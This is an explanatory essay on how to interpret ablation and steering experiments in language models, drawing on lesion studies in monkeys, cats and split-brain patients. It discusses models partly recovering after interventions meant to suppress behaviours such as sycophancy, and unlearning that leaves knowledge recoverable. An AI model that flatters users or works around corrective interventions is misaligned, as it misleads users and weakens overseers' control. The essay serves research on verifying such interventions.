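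Steering in the other direction also distinguishes the counterweight from the backup. If the researcher adds 0.5 to the activation, the counterweight pushes back by 0.75, so the behavior increases less than expected. The backup is already off, so it has no effect.

Iterative refinement and the counterweight account predict similar results for any one direction. Under iterative refinement, later layers add more as the draft gets worse and less as it gets better, though they should stop once they have closed the gap. To distinguish the two accounts, the researcher needs a second direction that leaves the same job undone to the same degree. Later units should respond about equally to both directions if they are finishing the job, but if they are counterweights, each should respond to a direction according to how strongly its weights connect it to that direction.

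In practice the curves will be harder to read. The same α is a different dose on each prompt, so the researcher should convert it to λ before averaging. Results from very strong steering are also ambiguous, because a counterweight's response levels off outside the normal range and can then look like a backup that has fully switched on. A unit may not fit either description exactly, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out units that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. They also measured only one answer token in each case, so their results don't show how a behavior might recover over many generated tokens. Finding backups hidden behind other backups requires ablating several components together.

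## Redundant components and lesions at several sites

Suppose either of two parts is enough to produce a behavior. Removing only one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would stop the behavior. Repeating the single tests more carefully doesn't correct the error. GPT-2's name movers and their backup heads are an example from a language model. One of the best-studied examples in the brain concerns eye movements.

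### Two pathways for moving the eyes

When something appears at the edge of vision, the eyes jump to it in a rapid movement called a saccade. The frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus can each trigger a saccade, and both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Schiller, True and Conway (1979) reported in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* that disrupting either pathway alone in monkeys caused only subtle deficits, while disrupting both abolished the control of saccades.

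MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes one of the tests. Monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board while the researchers recorded where they looked. Removing either structure alone on both sides of the brain had a fairly small effect. When the researchers removed both structures completely, the monkeys made practically no eye movements toward the apple, but they still picked out the pieces and ate them, so a general breakdown is an unlikely explanation. The review *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* adds that monkeys recovered from losing the frontal eye fields alone but showed little recovery after losing both structures.

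Permanent lesions suggest that a monkey can manage without the colliculi or without the frontal eye fields, but temporary inactivation suggests that it needs each of them. According to *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model*, monkeys with large muscimol injections in both colliculi could no longer make saccades to things they saw. Dias and colleagues found that injecting drugs into the frontal eye fields had much larger effects than surgical removal has in the long term.

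Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment on this conflict in which researchers silenced the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye fields. If the two pathways were independent, the stimulation should have worked as usual, but it evoked a saccade only about half the time, and the eyes then landed in unusually variable places. Bell and Bultitude conclude that the remaining structure can compensate, but only after the brain has had time to reorganize. Diaschisis could also contribute to the impairment, since the brainstem circuits may work badly when one of their usual inputs suddenly stops.

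The apparent size of a deficit also depends on the test. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, trained monkeys to look at two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times. On this task, losing the frontal eye fields alone caused large, long-lasting deficits in the speed and ordering of eye movements. The colliculus can apparently replace the frontal eye fields for simple saccades, but not when several targets compete.

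### Degeneracy and redundancy

Two parts are redundant in the strict sense if they are copies that do the same thing in the same way, and degenerate if they have different structures but can produce the same behavior. The frontal eye fields and the colliculus are degenerate, because their structures differ and Schiller and Chou could tell them apart with their task.

The distinction between exact copies and degenerate parts affects what a researcher should try after a lesion has no effect. If two parts are exact copies and either can do the whole job, no task will reveal the loss of one, so the researcher has to remove both. Degenerate parts usually differ on some task, so a harder or less familiar test may reveal the effect of a single lesion.

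*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) also distinguishes degeneracy within one brain, where several systems may be active together or some may stay latent, from degeneracy across people, where each person may rely on a single system but not everyone on the same one. If half of all people use system A and half use system B, destroying A abolishes the ability in half the patients, but the group average will look like a moderate deficit in everyone.

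A language model's prompts can vary in the same way. A model might flatter users by one route when they share a poem and by another when they state a false belief. Deleting the first route would then halve the overall rate of flattery, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a weaker tendency to flatter on every prompt.

### The Sprague effect

In some cases a second lesion restores what the first abolished. This is called the Sprague effect after James Sprague, who discovered it in cats in the 1960s. Damage to the visual cortex on one side made the cats ignore visual stimuli on the opposite side, and damage to the superior colliculus in the other hemisphere partly reversed this. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, report that later studies found such reversals whichever lesion came first, and also in rats. There are a few human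 cases too. One patient lost awareness of the left side after damage to the right parietal lobe and regained it after a second lesion, in the left frontal eye field.

After the second lesion, the animal orients without the visual cortex, although the first lesion seemed to show that orienting requires it. The usual explanation is that another part of the brain was inhibiting the remaining orienting system, and that the cortex had limited this inhibition.

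*Seeing without a Scene* explains that the inhibition comes from the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, whose fibers pass through the second colliculus on their way to inhibit the other. The original lesion had cut these fibers. Injecting the second colliculus with ibotenic acid, which kills neurons but spares passing fibers, does not restore orienting. Anyone who attributed the original recovery to the loss of collicular neurons would therefore have misidentified the source of the inhibition.

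Relearning could also produce such reversals. Sajid and colleagues simulated a system that hears words and repeats them. The intact system got 95 percent right, and a first lesion lowered this to 62 percent. A mild second lesion raised it to 84.5 percent because it made the system learn more from its mistakes, while a severe one lowered it to 34 percent. Sajid and colleagues meant the simulation to illustrate a possible mechanism, not to explain the results in Sprague's cats. Relearning could not produce a reversal in a language model with frozen weights, but released inhibition could.

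These results are hard to reconcile with the standard rules of lesion inference. In *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* (1999), Young, Hilgetag and Scannell built models of the orienting system that reproduced the paradoxical effects, and used them to explain why single and double dissociations can mislead. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), they damaged a simulated network of connections between the thalamus and the cortex, recorded how far activity fell in each part, and applied every conventional form of lesion inference to the results. All of them, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

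The simulation shows how easily these errors arise in a densely connected system, but not how often neuropsychologists have made them. Young and colleagues could, however, work out from lesion effects which structures contributed to which functions in a much simpler network that reproduced normal, lesioned and restored orienting. They needed to know the network's connections to do this, though that knowledge was not enough by itself.

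### A paradoxical effect in a fixed network

In Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing the whole neuron. A Sprague effect explains this difference. The weights were fixed, so no plasticity was involved.

The neuron, called node 0, selects "no action". An input neuron, node −4, excites it strongly, and the self-connection holds it down. The combinations give:

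| Connection from node −4 to node 0 | Node 0's self-connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal play |
| Cut | Intact | Normal play |
| Intact | Cut | The network chooses "no action" far too often |
| Cut | Cut | Normal play |

In the third case, node 0 outcompetes the neuron for one of the network's most common moves, and the score drops sharply. Also cutting the input from node −4 removes node 0's excitation, so node 0 no longer needs inhibition.

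Single lesions had ranked two input neurons, nodes −1 and −9, as the most important and node 0 as nearly irrelevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many combinations of neurons and averaged the effect of removing each one. This analysis ranked node 0 first and gave node −4 a clearly negative value. The same analysis of the connections ranked the self-connection highest and the input from node −4 lowest. The mechanism in the table explains the values of these two connections well. It explains less clearly why node 0 as a whole ranks first, since a removed neuron can't select "no action".

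They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more, but the size of these changes was unrelated to the ranking from combined lesions. The agreement between the two measurements seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking, but both came from the same single lesions and so could miss the same effects.

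### Averaging over every combination

The averages that Fakhar and Hilgetag computed are called Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they are a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine that we remove every part of a system and then restore the parts one at a time in random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment we restore it. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, give the formula

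γ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where n is the number of parts and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are intact. The sum runs over all n! orderings, and P is the set of parts restored before part i in each ordering.

Take two perfect backups, A and B. The score is 1 if at least one of them is intact and 0 if both are gone. There are two orderings:

- If we restore A first, the score rises from 0 to 1. Restoring B then adds nothing.
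- If we restore B first, B adds 1 and A adds nothing.

Each part therefore has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = ½, even though lesioning either one alone has an effect of 0.

In a Sprague pair, B disrupts the behavior and A suppresses B. The score is 0 if only B remains and 1 otherwise, including when both are gone.

- If we restore A first, the score stays at 1, and it stays there when we restore B.
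- If we restore B first, the score falls from 1 to 0, so B adds −1. Restoring A brings it back to 1, so A adds 1.

A's value is (0 + 1)/2 = ½ and B's is (0 − 1)/2 = −½. Single lesions would have shown that losing A is disastrous and that losing B has no effect, but they would not have revealed that B causes the trouble.

Shapley values also have a blind spot. If A and B are both necessary, so that the score is 1 only when both are intact, whichever part we restore second adds 1 and the other adds 0. The values are again ½ and ½, the same as for the two backups. To distinguish these cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag used a measure of interaction. With only two parts, it is the joint contribution of A and B minus what each contributes when the other is gone:

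| | Effect of losing A alone | Effect of losing B alone | Shapley values of A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect backups | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Both necessary | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Sprague pair | 1 | 0 | ½, −½ | 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1 |

A negative interaction indicates that the parts' functions overlap. The two single-lesion columns together identify all three arrangements, which no single column does. But in a real system, zeros in both columns could equally come from parts that have nothing to do with the behavior. Only removing both parts together can distinguish these from backups.

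### The cost of combined lesions

A system with n parts has 2ⁿ possible combinations of lesions. Eight brain regions give 256, and the 19 neurons of the Space Invaders network give 524,288. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would give about 2 × 10⁴³, too many to test.

Researchers therefore sample random orderings and average over them. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000. For GPT-2's heads, the same number would require running about 143,000 damaged versions of the model, each on a full set of prompts, which is feasible but takes a lot of computation. Measuring interactions between pairs takes even more, so Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the sample to 100 orderings and examined only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cutoff was arbitrary and that it affected how many Sprague pairs they found.

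Clinical researchers can't choose their lesions. Zavaglia and colleagues had data on 148 stroke patients, fewer than 80 for each hemisphere, and needed scores for all 256 combinations of eight regions. They trained a statistical model on their data to predict the missing scores, so the resulting values depend on how accurate those predictions are.

Sampling creates a different problem in language models. In a random ordering, half of the other parts are missing on average when we restore the one of interest. Only about a tenth of orderings would leave fewer than 15 of GPT-2's other 143 heads missing. A head's Shapley value would therefore mostly describe its contribution to models that may be too damaged to write a sentence. Testing small groups of heads is probably a better way to study the working model. GPT-2's heads form 10,296 pairs, which is few enough to test, but testing pairs will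 miss a behavior with three backups.

### How much to suppress at once

Someone who wants to suppress a behavior by steering has to decide how many directions to delete, in how many layers, and at which token positions. If the model holds the same information in several places, a deletion that is too narrow will look like evidence that the deleted direction doesn't matter.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, give a striking example. They studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. For each word in the vocabulary, they computed a direction in the middle layers that tends to promote that word at the end of the current loop. They took 42 prompts that the model answered correctly and deleted the direction for the concept on which each answer depended, at every token position. They also tried deleting ten directions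 at once. The table shows how many answers stayed correct:

| Where they deleted | One concept direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Loops 2, 3 and 4, control directions | 42 of 42 | 37 of 42 |

The cell next to the first suggests that the model relies heavily on the middle layers of loop 2 for these answers, though the first cell alone would suggest that it doesn't use them. Wang and Reid's explanation is that later loops can rebuild a single deleted direction from what remains, but not ten.

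They saw this rebuilding more directly in a related experiment, in which they replaced one concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they replaced the concept only in loop 2, the model switched to the new answer in 21 percent of trials. In the failures, the new answer typically rose to seventh place among the model's candidate words by the end of loop 2, then fell to 44th by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Replacing the concept in loops 2, 3 and 4 raised the success rate to 38 percent, but doubling the strength of the replacement in all three loops lowered it to 7 percent.

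However, the deletions that gave 42 and 6 differed in more than width. The single direction belonged to the concept in question, while the ten were the word directions that best reconstructed the activation at each layer and position. The wider deletion may therefore have removed the answer itself, or the model's representation of the question. The control deleted the directions of ten random words, which probably accounted for much less of the activation than the ten best ones, so some of the difference between 6 and 37 may reflect how much activity each deletion removed.

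The result also varied a lot between models. Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer that runs each layer once, kept 26 of 36 answers after losing one direction and 23 after losing ten. In Huginn-0125, which repeats a block of four layers 16 times, deleting a direction near the end did as much damage as deleting it in three separate stretches of repetitions. Deleting it only in the middle stretch did no damage. Huginn receives the original input again at every repetition, and Wang and Reid found that it recomputes its content within about two repetitions. Researchers need to intervene only in the last few repetitions of Huginn, but in every remaining loop of Ouro.

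The choice of layer can matter less in other models. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tracked how clearly the activations of 35 models separate seven concepts, such as negation and certainty, at each layer. The separation often had several peaks at different depths, which suggests that a model may form a concept more than once. In models that encode a concept redundantly across layers, the choice of layer for ablation hardly mattered. Henry had wrongly predicted that the middle of the zone where a concept forms would be the best place. But he measured the separation inside the model, not the model's behavior, so the best layer for steering could still differ.

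Attention heads can copy information from any earlier token position. If a researcher deletes a sycophancy direction only at the last token of the prompt, attention heads in a later layer may copy the same information from the words in which the user stated an opinion. Wang and Reid prevented this within the layers they covered by deleting the direction at every position.

It therefore makes sense to first suppress the behavior in all layers and at all positions, check that it stops, and then restore one layer or group of positions at a time to see where it returns. Starting from the intact model and adding one deletion at a time may produce a long series of null results, because each deletion leaves the other copies in place.

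### Erasing a concept repeatedly

Researchers can also find the directions to delete one after another. In iterative erasure, they train a linear classifier to recognize a concept from the activations and delete the direction it uses. They then train a new classifier on what is left and repeat the process until the classifier does no better than guessing. If the deleted directions v₁ to vₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the result is

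h′ = h − (v₁·h)v₁ − … − (vₖ·h)vₖ

The deleted directions must be at right angles to each other, because otherwise deleting the second can restore activity along the first. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 1). Deleting v₁ gives (0, 1), and deleting v₂ from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component of −0.48 along v₁. Researchers avoid this by replacing v₂ with the part of it at right angles to v₁, scaled to length 1, which here is (0, 1).

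The number of rounds measures how many directions that kind of classifier can find, which may not be the number the model uses. For example, suppose that honest answers have the activation (0, 0), while flattering answers have (1, 0) on prompts about poems and (0, 1) on prompts about false beliefs. With equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, the average for flattery is (0.5, 0.5), so the usual steering vector points along (1, 1). Deleting that direction changes the flattering activations to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

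Half of each original signal is still there, but the average for flattery is now (0, 0), the same as for honesty. A second difference of averages would be zero, and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, would also find no direction that separates the two. The researcher would stop after one round, even though a later layer that reads either coordinate could still trigger flattery. The researcher can fix this by computing a direction for each kind of prompt, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and deleting both. The problem parallels degeneracy across people, with prompts in place of patients.

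The different kinds are rarely known in advance, but a researcher can find them from the model's behavior. After deleting the first direction, the researcher runs the model on new prompts and computes a new direction from the flattering answers that remain. The researcher then deletes both directions and repeats the process until the rate of flattery stops falling, rather than until a classifier fails. This version can find routes that the original examples missed.

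### When a joint lesion misleads

A wide enough deletion will stop any behavior because the model will no longer write sensible text. Han and colleagues' wider lesions also impaired performance on tasks from other domains. A large effect from a joint lesion is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless other abilities survive, as when the monkeys could still pick out and eat the apple.

Even a selective deficit can lead researchers to credit the wrong structure. Bell and Bultitude describe experiments in which removing either the amygdala or the hippocampus only mildly impaired monkeys' memory for objects, while removing both impaired it severely. This is the same pattern as with the eye movements, and researchers concluded that the two structures were responsible for recognition memory. But the surgeons could not remove both by suction without damaging the cortex next to them. When researchers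 later damaged that cortex and spared the amygdala and hippocampus, the monkeys had a similar deficit. Destroying both structures with a toxin that spared the cortex did not affect memory.

A set of ten deleted directions can likewise include some that have nothing to do with the target concept. Deleting random sets matched for activity would show how much of the harm comes from the size of the deletion. The monkey experiments suggest a further control for Ouro, in which a researcher deletes the other directions in the set but keeps the part of the activation along the concept's own direction. If the answers still disappeared, this would suggest that the concept's direction, like the amygdala and hippocampus in the monkeys, had been removed along with whatever was actually needed.

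## Recovery while the model is writing

Even when an intervention deletes a direction in every layer and at every position, the removed information can return through the text the model writes, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. Unlike self-repair, this recovery takes many passes through the layers, so an experiment that measures only the next token can't detect it.

Suppose an ablation prevents a model from multiplying 17 by 24 in one step. The model fails if it has to answer immediately, but if it can write first, it may produce 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. It then only has to add two numbers that are now in its input. The model recovers because the written numbers make the missing step unnecessary, not because a later layer has taken it over.

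### Patients who reach the same score another way

Patient Care Online's *Markings on a paper by elderly man* describes a patient who had permanently lost part of his visual field. On Albert's test, in which patients cross out lines scattered over a page, he missed only one line. He moved his head and the paper as he worked, and kept looking back over the lines he had already marked. A clinician who saw only the finished page could easily have overlooked the deficit.

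Split-brain patients compensate in more elaborate ways. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut their corpus callosum, the main connection between the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, and usually only the left one controls speech. Patients therefore often say they saw nothing when a picture appears on the left, even though they can pick out the object with their left hand. In daily life they seem normal. According to *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited*, only sensitive tests reveal their deficits, and over time they develop other ways to share information between the hemispheres.

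One of these ways is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere informs the other through behavior, such as slight eye or face movements. In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues recount experiments that two of them, Steven Hillyard and Michael Gazzaniga, published in 1971. Patients L.B. and C.C. could say which of two numbers had appeared on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. L.B. could also name any number from 2 to 9, and his response time rose linearly with the number. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". It was unclear whether the signal passed through tiny muscle movements or through deeper brain connections that the surgery had spared.

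*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes another experiment, in which the detour was visible. A digit appeared on the patient's left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right answer. One hemisphere seems to have been cueing the other, though the paper points out that he may have known the digit and only had trouble saying it.

Sometimes information from a split-brain patient's two hemispheres is combined only in what the patient draws. When researchers showed "bow" to one of patient J.W.'s hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if the hemispheres had shared the idea. But when they showed him "hot" and "dog", he never drew a hot dog. He drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Volz and colleagues explain that both hemispheres could control the same hand.

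More than ten years after his surgery, J.W. also began to name pictures shown in his left visual field, and got about a quarter right. Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues (1995), in *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli*, considered three explanations: information was crossing through deeper connections, he was cross-cueing, or his right hemisphere had gained control of speech. Cross-cueing works best with a small set of familiar answers, so they used pictures he couldn't predict. In most of the experiments he also held a bite bar in his teeth, which limited silent speech. He matched words across the two halves of his visual field no better than chance, which counts against a transfer of the words' spelling or sound inside the brain.

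Baynes and colleagues concluded that J.W.'s right hemisphere could now control speech, though the other two routes probably helped. He once correctly read the word "dog" on his left, but when the researchers asked him to elaborate, he said it "looked like a hound dog". His left hemisphere had apparently learned the word by hearing him say it, then made up a picture to go with it.

How a test is run can matter as much as which answers it allows. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that a split-brain patient, DDC, was very poor at matching two stimuli on opposite sides of the point he was looking at, but could combine information from both sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time. The proposed explanation is that information can pass between the hemispheres by a slow, conscious route, which need not involve any visible behavior.

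### Restarts under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a steered model sometimes abandons its answer and starts again. They gave five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. They added the direction of one unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature to the residual stream at every token the model generated, and adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the responses and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, for example with "wait, that's not right".

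In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered toward body positions while it explained how to calculate probability. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses. In about half of these, or 3.8 percent of all responses, the last attempt scored higher than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models restarted and improved in less than 1 percent of responses. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. When steered with vectors computed from Wikipedia article titles, Llama-3.3-70B improved after a restart in 3.6 percent of 278 responses, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

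McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether the difference between models comes from size, architecture or training, and the depth of the intervention may also contribute. They steered Llama-3.3-70B 41 percent of the way through its layers and the others 48 to 62 percent of the way through, so the largest model had a larger share of its layers left to process the change. They chose the layer for Llama-3.3-70B partly because its recoveries were easier to interpret there.

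Restarts were also most common in a narrow range of steering strengths just below the calibrated one. Weaker steering left little to correct, and much stronger steering made the text repetitive. A researcher who tested only a very strong vector could therefore wrongly conclude that the model never recovers.

### What triggers a restart

The trials without steering show that steering leads to restarts, but not what triggers them. The trigger could be the disturbance in the activations or the off-topic words already in the response. The unsteered trials can't distinguish the two, because unsteered answers scored 91 on average and so contained little to correct. A vector added at layer 33 can affect layers 1 to 32 only through the text, so those layers process a stray paragraph about body positions exactly as they would in an unsteered model.

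To separate the two triggers, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and had the unsteered model continue from them as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95 percent of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. These rates are lower than in the main experiment because the researchers had to choose questions on which the off-topic text was long enough.

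Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful correction less likely. This doesn't rule out that the disturbance inside the steered model also contributes. The experiments cover three of the four combinations needed to find out:

| Text so far | Restarts without steering | Restarts with steering |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | 0% | Not reported |
| Off topic | 7.0–13.5% | 2–3% |

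Restarts in the missing cell would be evidence that the model detects the disturbance internally, because the text would contain nothing to correct. The researcher would have to count only restarts that occur before the steered text drifts off topic.

### Staying on topic after the restart

Once the model has restarted, the steering is still pushing it off topic at every token. The new on-topic text might be enough to keep it on course, because models tend to continue in the manner of what they have just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes of recovery from Llama-3.3-70B. They scored steered text for relevance under three conditions, on a different scale from the main experiment:

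| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered, with no text supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered, after on-topic text from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Steered, the model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The supplied text, which was as long as the model's own corrected text, raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own recovery was about 46 points above the baseline. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the sustained recovery. The rest could come from internal mechanisms, or from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than ordinary on-topic text. In a natural recovery, the input also still contains the failed attempt and the admission of a mistake.

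Selection could also explain part of the gap. The researchers define successful resistance as a restart after which the last attempt scores higher than the first. If all 447 episodes met this definition, the third condition contains only texts in which the score rose, whereas the new continuations in the second condition were not filtered this way. A fairer test would cut each response just after the restart phrase, have the steered model continue from there several times, and average the scores.

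### Ablating 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features inside Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to restarts. They found 26 whose activity differed between questions paired with their own answers and questions paired with answers to something else. Clamping these features to zero during steering lowered the restart rate by 25 percent, from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Clamping random features matched for how often and how strongly they were active gave a rate of 7.9 percent, so the reduction was specific to the chosen set.

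Three-quarters of the restarts remained, however, and the features are a mixed group. Only about half were more active on off-topic text. Their automatically generated labels, which are often unreliable, include "End of complete thought or statement" and others that concern a text's structure more than its topic. The researchers therefore call the features "self-correction-associated" and don't claim to have found an off-topic detector.

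The test on 20 new questions is weaker evidence than it first appears. The paper reports that ablation reduced successful recoveries by 30 to 45 percent, but by its own figures, ablating all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 24 percent. With about 240 responses in each condition, that is 12 recoveries against 9, a difference that may be due to chance. Ablating only the features that were more active off topic, or only the others, seemed to reduce recoveries more than ablating both groups together, but this may also be due to chance.

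Because the judge counted explicit restarts, the experiment can't distinguish an ablation that prevents recovery from one that only makes recovery less likely to include an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues stress that they didn't measure recovery without one. They tried a second judge that looked for a gradual return to the topic, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average of 3.3 to responses that this judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery, in some cases because the responses had never gone off topic. The smaller models may therefore recover more often than their restart rates suggest.

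A model can also use restart phrases more often without correcting itself more effectively. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic raised its restart rate to 31.7 percent, again with a similar success rate.

### A distraction is easier to correct than an absence

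These experiments added an unwanted topic, whereas reducing sycophancy means suppressing a behavior. When body positions appear in an answer about probability, the error is visible, and the model can still use the question in its input to correct it. A frank answer from a model whose flattery has been suppressed contains no such error, so the model has little reason to restart. The researchers also excluded more abstract features, because models have trouble recognizing steering toward them as abnormal. Flattery is probably more like those features than like body positions. Llama-3.3-70B's resistance to distraction therefore doesn't show that it would resist the suppression of a behavior.

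Suppressed behavior could also return through the text the model writes. If a model begins by restating the user's opinion, that sentence can influence later tokens toward agreement, even if the intervention has removed the same information from the activations. To check for this, researchers have to score whole responses as well as next tokens.

Longer responses also give a behavior more chances to appear. Suppose a steered model has a 5 percent chance of flattering the user in each sentence, whatever it has written before. Flattery will then appear in 5 percent of one-sentence answers and in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, of 20-sentence answers, even without any recovery. A better test varies the response length and compares the rate per sentence. A rate that rises as the response goes on would suggest recovery, though the text already written may not be the cause.

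A researcher can require an immediate answer in one condition and allow written reasoning in another, which serves the same purpose as J.W.'s bite bar. If the model lacks an ability in the first condition but shows it in the second, the written steps may have replaced what the intervention removed. The number of tokens before the answer is then roughly comparable to L.B.'s response time, since compensating through written steps makes the response longer.

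A researcher can extend the direct comparison of next-token probabilities to a whole response by feeding the steered and unsteered models the same fixed text and recording the probability of each next token. The researcher then lets the steered model write freely. If flattery stays suppressed throughout the fixed text but returns in free writing, the researcher can give the steered model the opening of one of those free responses and, separately, a neutral opening of the same length. If flattery returns only after the first opening, the model's own earlier words are causing it to return.

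## Removed, masked, rerouted or disrupted

Suppose a researcher deletes a direction from a model's activations, and the share of sycophantic answers falls from 60 to 15 percent. This could have happened in four ways:

- Removal: neither the original route nor any other produces the behavior over a stated range of inputs and conditions.
- Masking: the underlying computation still runs, but the intervention blocks its expression.
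- Rerouting: another pathway now produces the behavior, or a variant of it that the measurement misses.
- Disruption: the behavior is gone because the intervention has impaired the model in general.

All four could produce the same score. Suppose a user shares a bad poem. After removal, the model judges it as it would a stranger's. After masking, the model still leans toward a favorable verdict because the user wrote the poem, but it doesn't express the praise. After rerouting, it may leave out the poem's faults instead of praising it, which a classifier that only detects praise will count as honest. After disruption, it rambles without flattering the user. The 45-point drop could also be a mixture, with some prompts in each group.

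With steering, removal can only mean that the behavior is absent while the intervention is on, since the weights don't change.

### What each outcome predicts

Other tests can separate the outcomes because each outcome predicts a different set of results:

| Test | Removal | Masking | Rerouting | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New phrasings and indirect questions | Stays low | Returns on some | Returns on some, or in a new form | Stays low |
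| Unrelated abilities | Intact | Intact | Intact | Impaired |
| Matched random directions | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Similar drop |
| Suppressing likely backups too | Little further change | Little further change | Drops further | Other abilities drop further |
| Reading a later variable that the behavior needs | Absent | Present | Present | Degraded, like other variables |
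| Raising the strength | Stays low | Stronger prompts need stronger steering | Stops falling or partly recovers | Falls along with other abilities |
| Lifting the steering after the prompt | Returns slowly or in part | Returns at once | Returns in its original form | Returns as the text becomes coherent |
| Relearning, compared with a model that never had the behavior | Equally slow | Faster | Faster | Other abilities return too, or nothing does |

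These are tendencies, and no single row separates all four outcomes. Removal and masking are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a mask that works on every prompt gives the same results as removal in the first four rows.

Rephrasing the questions is the easiest way to test whether knowledge has been removed, and it has shown that many apparent removals were not real. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) examined two methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Accuracy on the "forgotten" material could rise more than tenfold when they simply reworded the question or put five worked examples before it.

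The researcher can't use the deleted direction as the later variable, because the intervention itself sets the activity along it to zero. For the poem, a better choice would be the model's verdict on the poem's quality, as represented in a later layer. The researcher also has to show that the model uses this variable, for example by copying its value from one prompt to another and checking that the answer changes.

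Turning off the steering for a whole run is uninformative because the behavior returns in every case. A more useful test is to let the steered model read the prompt, then turn the steering off before it answers while keeping its stored activations. If steering only masked the behavior, those activations already contain what the model needs to flatter the user, but if steering prevented the computation, the model has to redo it from the words of the prompt.

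### Relearning as a test of removal

Most of the evidence for the last row comes from models whose weights researchers have changed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took three small models trained to pick out names in text and zeroed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms and is 1 when there are neither, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915. The concept had moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had already responded to words with similar meanings.

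The model may have learned the task again, because the training data contained the right answers, although the result looks like rerouting. There was no comparison model that had never learned the task. In DistilGPT2, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that their chosen neurons were special, but it could equally reflect the greater damage done by random pruning.

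Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to retrain a model without teaching it the answers. They had a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, and split the facts into two groups, T and V. They then retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on V must come from information that was still in the weights. They measured

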